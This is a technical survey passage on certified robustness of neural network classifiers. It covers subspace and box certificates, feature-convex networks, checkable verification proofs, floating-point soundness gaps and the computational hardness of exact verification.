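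Suppose all inputs lie in the unit ball of n-dimensional space, and a classifier withstands l2 changes of up to ε on all but a share δ of the data. Then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of its data lies at least ε inside the set of inputs assigned to that class. Removing a layer of thickness ε from this set leaves at most (1 − ε)^n of its volume. For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is less than 10^−35, so nearly all the data of the class occupy a tiny part of the set.

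Two classes could occupy the same small set, so small volume alone is not enough for robustness. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Each class must have a small set that contains all but a share δ of its data, and at most a share γ of that class's data may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then predict a class on the inputs that are within ε of that class's set and no other class's. Its robust error is at most δ + γ. The proof gives no method for finding the sets, which may have very complicated shapes.

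Real images meet the volume condition easily. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) drew a box around each class in several image collections, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32×32 pixels, the box around a typical class fills about 10^−1067 of the space of possible images. But the box around all 15 classes together fills only about 10^−574 of that space, so the small volumes are little help in judging whether the classes are far apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally intractable to check on real images.

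They also found that attacks became easier at higher resolution, even though the classes filled a smaller share of the space. For one network with a denoising step, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool 90% of the seed images fell to a quarter of its value when the resolution rose from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total l2 change roughly tripled, and whether attacks became easier depends on the measure.

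### A polyhedron plus a cone

Pal and colleagues then build a classifier for data near a union of low-dimensional linear subspaces, such as lines or planes through the origin, with one subspace for each class. It has no trained weights and uses the training images s_1, …, s_M directly. To classify an input x, it approximates x by a weighted sum of training images, choosing the weights c_i to minimise

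the sum of all |c_i| + (λ/2)·(l2 length of the error)².

The first term favours sums that use few images. If x lies near the subspace of its class, those images should mostly come from that class. The constant λ sets the penalty for an inexact approximation.

The dual of this problem is to find the point nearest to λx in the polyhedron P of all vectors d with |s_i·d| ≤ 1 for every training image s_i. A training image is active if |s_i·d| = 1 at that point, and only active images can have non-zero weights. The classifier predicts the most common label among the active images.

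The certified region consists of the inputs with the same active images as x. Let F be the face of P that contains the nearest point, and let V be the cone of all non-negative combinations of the active images, after reversing the sign of any image for which s_i·d = −1. If we start at any point in F and add a vector in V, the starting point is still the nearest point of P. So every input x' for which λx' lies in F + V has the same active images as x and receives the same class.

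For example, take two training points, (1, 0) with class A and (0, 1) with class B, and let λ = 2. P is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. For the input x = (1, 0.2), the point λx = (2, 0.4) is nearest to (1, 0.4) on the right-hand side of the square. Only the first training point is active, so the prediction is A. F is that side without its corners, and V contains all steps to the right. After division by λ, the certified region is the strip

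x1 ≥ 0.5 and −0.5 < x2 < 0.5.

The largest l2 ball around x in this strip has radius 0.3, because x2 can rise by at most 0.3, but x1 can increase without limit. In general, the cone contains every positive multiple of the active training images, so an attacker can add any amount of them without changing the prediction. If images are scaled to length 1, only a bounded part of this region contains valid inputs.

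### Comparing the polyhedron with a ball

Pal and colleagues compare their classifier with randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If a share p of all noisy copies would receive that class, the certified l2 radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p has to be estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability.

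The experiment used MNIST images scaled to length 1, with 10,000 training images for the new classifier. Attacks on a smoothed convolutional network altered 100 test images but kept each one inside the polyhedron certified for the original. At a radius of about 0.06, the network's certified accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy under attack fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.4. The new classifier's accuracy stayed at about 97%.

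The attacks could not have succeeded against the new classifier because they were confined to the region where its prediction provably cannot change. The result shows that the polyhedra include images on which the smoothed network fails, but not that the new classifier is more robust overall. An attack allowed to leave the polyhedron did find images that changed the new classifier's prediction.

The smoothed network's certificates were also smaller than necessary, because Pal and colleagues estimated p from only 100 noisy copies. Even if all 100 agree, the lower bound on p at their 99.9% confidence level is 0.933, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be 3.8σ.

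Comparing the regions directly would require computing the largest l2 ball around x inside the polyhedron. Pal and colleagues give an optimisation problem for its radius, but it has one constraint for every corner of F, and in high dimensions there can be far too many corners to list. The printed formula also appears to be wrong, because it measures distances to hyperplanes through the origin. It gives −0.2 instead of 0.3 in the two-point example. Neither problem affects the polyhedron itself. Pal and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the new classifier to get l2 radii in practice.

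Finding the active images took 11.7 seconds per test image on one processor. Projecting attacked images back onto the polyhedron took another 18.1 seconds. The classifier has to solve its optimisation problem for every prediction, even when no certificate is needed.

### When the data are not near subspaces

The proof that F + V is safe does not use the assumption about subspaces, so it holds for any training images with any labels, even random ones. If the assumption fails, the certificate remains valid but the classifier loses accuracy. The active images may then come from several classes, and the certified prediction may be wrong throughout a large polyhedron.

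Even with ideal data, some inputs remain vulnerable because all linear subspaces meet at the origin. Pal and colleagues give an example in which two classes lie in thin slabs that cross at right angles inside a cube with sides of length 2. Inputs near the crossing cause their robust classifier to have an error of up to about 2ε, or 20% for ε = 0.1.

For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues first passed each photograph through part of a trained network, then applied the method to the resulting features instead of the pixels. Accuracy was higher with features that lay closer to a union of subspaces, as the assumption predicts. But the certified polyhedra contain features, and a tiny change to the pixels might move the features a long way. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026), which concerns a different feature-space certificate, explains that a radius in feature space must be divided by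 a proven Lipschitz constant of the feature map to give a radius for inputs. Pal and colleagues leave open whether their features are stable in this sense.

Later work kept the idea of small, separate sets but replaced the subspaces with boxes. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) train a classifier called Box-NN, which is made of many labelled boxes. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's limits, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so if the nearest box is at distance d1 and the nearest box with another label is at d2, changing fewer than (d2 − d1)/2 pixels cannot change the prediction. For example, if the distances are 3 and 30, the prediction stays the same when any 13 pixels change.

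Box-NN's median certified number of pixels was 13 on MNIST, compared with 12 for the best earlier method, and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 16 for the only earlier method tested. Box-NN loses some accuracy when the attacker can change only a few pixels, and boxes are hard to train on more complicated images.

Projecting inputs onto a single subspace can also enlarge a smoothing certificate. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects each input onto a low-dimensional subspace before adding noise. The projection removes any change perpendicular to the subspace, so a certified ball within the subspace extends to a cylinder in the full input space. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the certified regions were orders of magnitude larger in volume than those from earlier smoothing methods. But the classifier can't use any information the projection removes.

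### A tangent plane for one protected class

The sender of a spam email wants the filter to classify it as harmless, and has no reason to make a harmless email look like spam. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use this asymmetry to simplify certification. Their classifier has a single score g and predicts the protected class, here spam, wherever g is positive. They make g a convex function, which lies on or above each of its tangent planes:

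g(y) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(y − x) for every y.

Wherever the right-hand side is positive, g is positive too. The tangent plane at a single input therefore certifies an entire half-space, and the distance from x to its edge is

g(x) / (dual norm of ∇g(x)).

This resembles the linear lower bounds used by CROWN, but the tangent is valid for all inputs, so it needs no perturbation budget and no bounds on individual neurons.

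With one input, let g(x) = x² − 1, so the protected class consists of all inputs below −1 or above 1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6. The tangent there is 6y − 10, which is positive for y above 1.67. The certified radius is therefore 8/6 = 1.33, while the true radius is 2. The certificate also covers every input to the right of 3 but misses the protected inputs below −1.

In the toy network, the margin of class B over A, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 2, happens to be convex, so it lies above its tangents. At (1.5, 2) its gradient is (1, 1), and the tangent there certifies the half-plane x1 + x2 > 2 as class B. This gives the exact l∞ radius of 0.75, as CROWN does. The method certifies nothing for class A, because A's margin is concave and lies below its tangents.

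To make g convex, Pfrommer and colleagues use ReLU layers and allow only non-negative weights after the first layer. A ReLU of a convex function is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Each layer may also receive the original input with weights of any sign.

### What the feature map adds

If g is convex in the input itself, the inputs of the unprotected class always form a convex set. A classifier of this kind cannot protect a cluster of inputs surrounded by the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compute features φ(x) first and make the score convex in those features. For colour photographs they use

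φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|),

where μ is the average value of each colour channel and the absolute value applies to each coordinate separately.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, μ = 0, and the protected class is the interval between −1 and 1. The score 1 − |x| is not convex in x, but it is linear in the feature |x|, so the tangent plane in feature space works.

To carry the radius back to the input, divide it by the Lipschitz constant of φ:

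certified radius = g(φ(x)) / (Lipschitz constant of φ × dual norm of ∇g at φ(x)).

An input change of length r moves the features by at most r times the Lipschitz constant, so they stay inside the half-space. For this φ the constant is at most 1 in l∞, √2 in l2 and 2 in l1. At x = 0.2 in the example, the score is 0.8 and the formula gives radii of 0.8, 0.57 and 0.4. The true radius is 0.8 in all three norms, because they measure the same distance on a line. Using the Lipschitz constant can therefore understate the radius, here by up to half.

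The tangent certifies that every input whose features lie in the half-space is safe, including inputs outside the ball. For this φ, the certified inputs form a union of polyhedra, one for each choice of which coordinates lie above μ.

### Accuracy, speed and radii

The table compares feature-convex networks with Gaussian randomized smoothing and α,β-CROWN, using results reported by Pfrommer and colleagues. Each cell gives the accuracy without attacks and the time per input. For α,β-CROWN, the time is for testing only one radius, on a network with a single hidden layer.

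| Task | Feature-convex | Gaussian smoothing | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 99.0%; 0.0016 s | 99.8%; 2.2 s | 99.2%; 6.1 s |
| Malware images | 97.9%; 0.0030 s | 98.0%; 112 s | 97.7%; 6.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt or T-shirt | 83.1%; 0.0018 s | 80.5%; 2.4 s | 83.9%; 6.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, cat or dog | 68.0%; 0.0018 s | 65.0%; 5.8 s | 61.6%; 9.1 s |

Computing the certificate takes one forward and one backward pass. Pfrommer and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it was about equally accurate on both classes. Without this step the comparison would mean little, because a filter that marks every email as spam has an infinite certified radius for spam.

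Across pairs of MNIST digits, the median certified radii were on the order of 10 in l1, 2 in l2 and 0.1 in l∞. The l1 radii matched or beat every other method's on all four tasks. The l2 radii were usually slightly smaller than with Gaussian smoothing, and in l∞ a network designed for that norm did far better on MNIST. The l1 certificate divides by the largest entry of the gradient, while the l∞ certificate divides by the sum of all the entries. The largest entry tends to shrink as an image gains pixels and the score depends less on any one of them.

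The malware images have 512×512 pixels, each representing one byte of a program. For four malware families, the l1 radii ranged from roughly 5,000 to 12,000, so an attacker could overwrite at least 5,000 of the 262,144 bytes without escaping detection. But reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes without changing what the program does. The "clean" programs in this test were themselves malware from a single family, because licences generally prevent researchers from distributing ordinary programs.

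*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to 2,381 numerical features of a file. The l2 balls it certifies contain feature vectors, so they do not directly limit how many bytes of the file an attacker may edit.

### What is lost when both classes need protection

The spam filter's certificate does not protect legitimate email that an attacker wants blocked. Protecting both classes with tangent planes would require a margin that is both convex and concave. Only affine functions are both, so the classifier would have to be linear in its features.

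With more than two classes, giving every class a convex score does not work either, because the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest a convex score for the protected class and concave scores for the others, which makes all the protected class's margins convex. Alternatively, a feature-convex network can separate malware from clean files and pass the malware to an ordinary network that identifies its family. Their two-stage classifier was 96.5% accurate, but the certificate covers only the first decision, so an attacker may still be able to disguise one family as another.

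Convexity can also reduce accuracy on the task it suits. In the same comparison, a network with a known Lipschitz constant reached 76.1% accuracy on cats and dogs, while the feature-convex network reached 68.0%. A convex network that protects cats, trained without the feature map or altered copies of the training images, correctly classified only 73.4% of its training images and 57.3% of the test images.

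This happens even though convex functions can fit the training data. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reproduce each cat image as a weighted average of all the dog images and failed every time, so a convex set can contain all the dog images and no cat images. They prove that some convex network therefore classifies every training image correctly, and pose finding it as an open problem. A perfect fit might not help with new images, because even randomly labelled points can almost always be separated this way when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are points.

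## Checking the proof of a certified region

Anyone can check a feature-convex network's certificate by recomputing a single gradient. A verifier that has split a box into thousands of pieces is harder to audit, because running it again repeats any bug it has. A third party can check a reported counterexample by evaluating the network at that input, but to confirm that no counterexample exists, they need a proof that is almost as easy to check.

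The proof of a certified region lists pieces that cover the region and gives a few numbers for each piece. With these numbers, the network's exact weights and the inequalities that define the region, a third party can confirm by simple arithmetic that every margin is positive on each piece. The third party doesn't need to know how the verifier found the numbers.

### Wrong verdicts

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how, at VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so no result contradicted its claims. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

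The competition's scoring only partly guards against falsely reported proofs. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. But the right answer is usually unknown, so a tool that falsely reports a proof normally loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built test cases with known counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs within the perturbation budget, and used adversarial training to make these inputs hard for attacks to find. The 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Tests like these can reveal a bug but can't show that a particular verdict is right. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

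### Farkas' lemma

Within one linear region, where no neuron switches on or off, the margin is an affine function m(x). Write the inequalities of the piece as b_i − a_i·x ≥ 0, for i from 1 to p. They include the limits of the box and the conditions that keep each neuron on or off. If at least one point satisfies them all, Farkas' lemma states that m is non-negative on the whole piece exactly when there are non-negative numbers y_0, …, y_p such that

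m(x) = y_0 + y_1·(b_1 − a_1·x) + … + y_p·(b_p − a_p·x) for every x.

The numbers y_1 to y_p, called multipliers, are the proof. If they exist, m equals y_0 plus non-negative terms at every point of the piece, so it can't fall below y_0. The converse follows from linear programming duality, so every true claim of this kind has a proof. By the same duality, the largest possible y_0 is the minimum of m on the piece. A certificate needs y_0 to be greater than 0 to rule out ties.

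Take the toy network on the box of radius 1 around x0 = (−0.5, 0), in the piece where z1 is on and z2 is off. The margin of A over B is 2 − x1 − x2, and the box gives x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 1. With multipliers 1 and 1,

2 − x1 − x2 = 1·(0.5 − x1) + 1·(1 − x2) + 0.5.

The margin is therefore at least 0.5. A reader can check this by comparing the coefficients of x1 and x2 and the constants on the two sides. Checking requires no optimisation, although the verifier may have had to solve a linear program to find the multipliers.

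This proof uses only the limits of the box, but others also need the neurons' conditions. Consider the box of radius 0.7 around (1.5, 2), where the network predicts B. If both neurons are on, B's margin is 2·x1 − 2. At the box's left edge, where x1 = 0.8, this formula gives −0.4, but z2 is off there, so the formula doesn't apply. The proof for this piece uses the condition x1 − x2 ≥ 0, which keeps z2 on:

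2·x1 − 2 = (x1 − x2) + (x1 − 0.8) + (x2 − 1.3) + 0.1.

A piece may also be empty. In this box z1 is never off, because that would require −x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Adding this to x1 − 0.8 ≥ 0 and x2 − 1.3 ≥ 0 gives −2.1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. Another form of Farkas' lemma guarantees that every empty polyhedron has a contradiction of this kind. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that d + 1 inequalities are always enough, where d is the number of variables. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the proof needs at most 785 multipliers, however many neurons contribute inequalities. If the proof also treats the neurons' values as variables, they count towards d too.

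### Combining the pieces

For the box of radius 1 around x0, each of the four on/off patterns has a short proof.

| Neurons on | Margin of A over B | Rewritten as | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z1 only | 2 − x1 − x2 | (0.5 − x1) + (1 − x2) + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z2 only | 2 − x1 + x2 | (0.5 − x1) + (1 + x2) + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 2 − 2·x1 | 2·(0.5 − x1) + 1 | 1 |

The four pieces cover the whole box, because at any input each neuron's pre-activation is either at least 0 or at most 0, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box. A verifier can record this argument as a tree, with a neuron at each branching point and a set of multipliers at each leaf. The checker confirms that every branching point has both an "on" and an "off" branch, rebuilds each leaf's inequalities from the weights, and tests the multipliers.

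Linear relaxation can make the tree smaller. On the side where z1 is off, the margin is 2 − h, where h is the output of the other neuron. The upper line for that neuron gives h ≤ 0.375·(z2 + 2.5), and

2 − h = (0.375·(z2 + 2.5) − h) + 0.375·(0.5 − x1) + 0.375·(1 + x2) + 0.5.

One leaf now covers two patterns. But the line is valid only if z2 stays between −2.5 and 1.5, so the proof must also establish those limits. The upper limit, for example, follows from 1.5 − z2 = (0.5 − x1) + (1 + x2).

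Even with such shortcuts, a proof can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Such growth may be unavoidable. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that a method that always gave proofs of polynomial size would show that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

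### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues modified Marabou to write such a tree while it runs. Marabou assumes that a counterexample exists and looks for a contradiction, splitting neurons when necessary. In the toy piece where only z1 is on, a counterexample would satisfy x1 + x2 − 2 ≥ 0. Adding 0.5 − x1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x2 ≥ 0 gives the contradiction −0.5 ≥ 0, with the same multipliers as before.

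Marabou solves linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which adds multiples of equations to one another, so the search produces the multipliers as a by-product. Marabou may tighten its bounds on the variables thousands of times, and storing a proof for each step would take too much memory, so it keeps one set of multipliers for each current bound and updates it whenever the bound changes. Some deductions depend on the ReLU itself. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is also at most 5. Marabou stores these deductions as separate lemmas, and the checker compares each with a list of permitted rules.

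Isac and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where Marabou reported that 113 properties held. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the problems. Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, probably because of rounding errors. The solver cvc5 then proved each of these leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's results for them were right even though some of its multipliers were wrong. But the proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

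Later experiments showed how large the proofs can get. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which lemmas each leaf uses and delete the rest. They also delete lemmas whose bounds can be loosened without losing the contradiction. In the toy piece with z1 on, the proved minimum is 0.5, and loosening x2 ≤ 1 to x2 ≤ 1.4 would still leave a minimum of 0.1. If Marabou had used a lemma to tighten the limit from 1.4 to 1, it could delete that lemma.

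The table shows averages before and after this reduction. Proof size is the number of sets of multipliers, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 7.8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| MNIST robustness | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |
| Sentence rewordings (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |
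| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | 0.55 s → 0.58 s |

For the MNIST network, which has seven layers of 250 neurons, checking an unreduced proof took longer than finding it. Each problem concerned only one rival class, so certifying one image required nine proofs. Given five hours per problem, Marabou proved 107 of 189 problems without the reduction and 122 with it. Memory was the main obstacle on ACAS Xu, where 57 of 180 problems exceeded 16 gigabytes. Deleting unused lemmas eliminated these memory failures, but 29 problems then ran out of time.

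### Exact arithmetic

The checker is a program too, and Marabou's original one uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement called Imarabou, which calculates with exact numbers. It is written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra to prove that Imarabou's use of Farkas' lemma is correct, that splitting a neuron covers every case, and that the permitted rules for lemmas are valid. They left a proof of the entire checker for future work.

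Exactness made the checker much slower. On 90 robot-navigation problems, it took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues believe much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the program easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

Gokavarapu proposes that any verifier could export its multipliers as fractions for an exact checker. The weights can be converted exactly because every finite floating-point number is a fraction. The multipliers need more care because Gokavarapu's checker requires the coefficients on both sides to match exactly. If a solver returned 0.999 instead of 1 for the multiplier of 0.5 − x1 in the toy proof, the checker would reject it. Marabou's kind of check can tolerate such errors because it finds the worst value any leftover terms can take within the variables'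 bounds. Here the remainder is 0.5005 − 0.001·x1, which is still at least 0.5 on the box.

Gokavarapu gives worked examples but no experiments, so the size of such proofs for a real classifier is unknown. In the main example, two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the margin is 1/2 − ReLU(x1 − 3/4) − ReLU(x2 − 3/4). Multipliers of 1/4, 1/4, 1 and 1 prove that the margin is never negative, without splitting either neuron. However, the margin is zero at (1, 1), so a classifier would have a tie there rather than a certified prediction.

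### The program that runs

Even a flawless proof in exact arithmetic applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed program rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. For example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 1, but evaluating it from left to right in double precision gives 0, because double precision can't represent 2^53 + 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer. Software on parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

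These differences can invalidate a certificate. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They found images within the perturbation budget that the running network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. The minimum margin in these cases was close enough to zero for rounding to change its sign.

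An attacker who can design the network doesn't need a small margin to fool a verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but differently on particular hardware or software. Every verifier tested failed to bound what the deployed versions computed. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because it would still have checked the network as defined in exact arithmetic, not as deployed.

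Even a counterexample's validity can depend on the software used to check it. VNN-COMP 2026 evaluated all counterexamples with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible, but that those results still depend on the program.

One remedy is to prove that the margin is larger than any possible rounding error. A standard result in numerical analysis is that adding n numbers, in any order, gives an error of at most about n − 1 times the relative rounding error times the sum of their absolute values. In single precision, adding 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100 gives an error of at most about 0.006. For the sum with 2^53, the bound is about 4, which is large enough for a verifier to recognize that the result is unreliable. But errors in one layer pass to the next, so the verifier has to carry the bounds through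 the whole network. Jia and Rinard note that some certification methods already do this for simple implementations, but that faster convolution algorithms would need further work.

They also suggest using quantized networks, which replace floating-point numbers with integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if no number exceeds the available range, so a verifier can analyse exactly what the program computes. The proof then applies only to the quantized network, whose scores may differ from those of the original.

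## Why certified regions stay small, and when a large one misleads

A valid proof may cover only a small region because the exact region takes too long to compute, the verifier's bounds are loose, or the network has an adversarial example close to the input. In the toy network at x0, linear bounds certify a radius of 0.92, and more computation can raise this to the true radius of 1.25. No method can certify 1.3, because the network assigns class B to the corner (0.8, 1.3).

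### Exact answers are hard to compute

Finding a counterexample in a box is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks, and one hidden layer is enough to make it so. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. This is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The expression

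x1 − ReLU(2·x1 − 1)

equals the smaller of x1 and 1 − x1, so it is zero only when x1 is exactly 0 or 1. At such inputs, the expression

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

is 0 if the example clause holds and 1 if it fails. A network can add up these expressions for all the inputs and clauses. If the sum is the margin, it is never negative in the box, and it reaches zero exactly where the inputs satisfy the formula. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether the margin is positive throughout the box would therefore solve every such formula and show that P = NP. Computing the exact l∞ radius at the centre of the box is just as hard, because the radius is 1/2 if the formula has a solution and larger if it has none.

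Approximation is also hard, as Weng and colleagues' theorem shows for l1 changes. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Even a loose constant-factor approximation must distinguish a maximum of zero from a tiny positive one. Their theorem concerns outputs, so it does not directly limit how well a program can approximate a radius.

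Counting linear regions is #P-complete even with one hidden layer, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. We can turn any graph into such a network by making each node an input and each edge between nodes i and j a neuron with pre-activation x_i − x_j. Each on/off pattern then turns every edge into an arrow from the larger value to the smaller. The arrows can't form a loop, because the value falls along each arrow. Every loop-free choice of arrows occurs, so the number of linear regions is the number of such choices, and counting those is #P-complete. A triangle has eight possible patterns, but two of them form loops, which leaves six regions. It is therefore hard to predict how long a complete list of regions will be, but a search like GeoCert doesn't require the count and may stop after a handful of regions.

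All these constructions let the number of inputs grow, but a control system may have only five. Froese and colleagues ask whether having few inputs makes verification easy. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(h·d) linear regions, and a program can check them all in roughly that time. They prove that this is essentially optimal, assuming that logical formulas like the one above take exponential time to solve. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, so doubling the number of inputs roughly squares the worst-case time. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

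These theorems describe the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula allows about 10^51 linear regions, but Hyperlyve's complete list has 39,835. Some architectures also avoid part of the difficulty. Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for general networks with one hidden layer, but Froese and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time for convex networks when change is measured in the l1 norm.

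Exact verification also takes a lot of computation when the network has no linear regions. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power, so the decision boundary is the solution set of polynomial equations. At the nearest boundary point, the line back to the input meets the boundary at a right angle, which gives more polynomial equations. An exact algorithm finds all the solutions of the combined system, including complex ones, and keeps the nearest real one. In the plane, there are two solutions if the boundary is a circle and four if it is an ellipse. The general upper limit on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

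### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear relaxation avoids the exponential search but gives up some of the certified radius. Salman and colleagues asked how much of this loss comes from shortcuts, such as choosing the slopes by a simple rule, and how much from the triangles that replace the ReLUs. Each triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between the neuron's lower and upper bounds, so no convex relaxation that treats the neurons one at a time can do better than the best triangles. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method are all subject to it. So is a dual of the original, unrelaxed problem, which gives the same bounds even though one might expect tighter ones.

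At x0 in the toy network, the barrier is a radius of 0.92, which the linear bounds already reach. In the box of radius 1, the triangles allow each neuron to output 1.125 at (0.5, 0), where it actually outputs 0.5, so B's score could reach 2.25.

Salman and colleagues measured the barrier on trained networks by solving linear programs, first for the bounds of every hidden neuron and then for every rival class. This took more than 22 processor-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the upper limit each method proved on the robust error.

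| Training | Budget | Error found by attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangles | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, most of the gap remained even with the best triangles. The mixed-integer solver is exact, but on these networks it reached its one-hour limit per image for many images. On networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, all the methods nearly agreed. The barrier therefore depends heavily on the training method.

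Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images for each network. For ordinary and adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the adversarial changes an attack found on MNIST, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap may exist because the attack missed smaller adversarial changes.

### How verifiers get past it

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately and never split it. Branch and bound splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases. For the toy box of radius 1.2, the linear bound on the margin is −0.85, which is too low to certify the box. Splitting both neurons gives four pieces, and the margin is affine on each. Its minimum over all four is 0.1, so the prediction cannot change anywhere in the box. Given enough time, splitting can always reach the exact answer.

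Cutting planes are extra inequalities that link several neurons. In the toy box of radius 1, the two neurons' outputs never add up to more than 1.5. Adding this inequality to the triangles raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.5, so the verifier doesn't need to split. For a general radius r above 0.25, the limit on the sum is 2r − 0.5, which recovers the true radius of 1.25. Useful inequalities are harder to find in a large network. GCP-CROWN can take them from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS derives them from combinations of neuron states that the search has already ruled out.

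*Clip-and-Verify* improves the bounds on hidden neurons after each split. Older verifiers usually compute these bounds once and keep them, because recomputing them takes too long. For one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, a full recalculation takes 10 seconds for each piece. *Clip-and-Verify* can update the bounds in 0.3 seconds by shrinking the input box and reusing the old linear functions. It also has a more accurate method, which the toy network can illustrate. On the side of the radius-1 box where z1 is on, adding a non-negative multiple of z1 to z2 can only raise it, so for any β ≥ 0

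z2 ≤ z2 + β·z1 = (1 + β)·x1 + (β − 1)·x2.

With β = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1.5, but with β = 1 it equals 2·x1, which is at most 1. β is the only number to choose, and the program finds its best value by sorting the points where a coefficient changes sign.

On a control benchmark, the more accurate method cut the number of pieces from 142 million to 5.3 million. It also let the same verifier complete a proof for a simulated drone that it could not finish in three days without the method, though the proof still took 29 hours and 1.5 billion pieces. On another benchmark, however, the running time nearly doubled even though the method halved the number of pieces.

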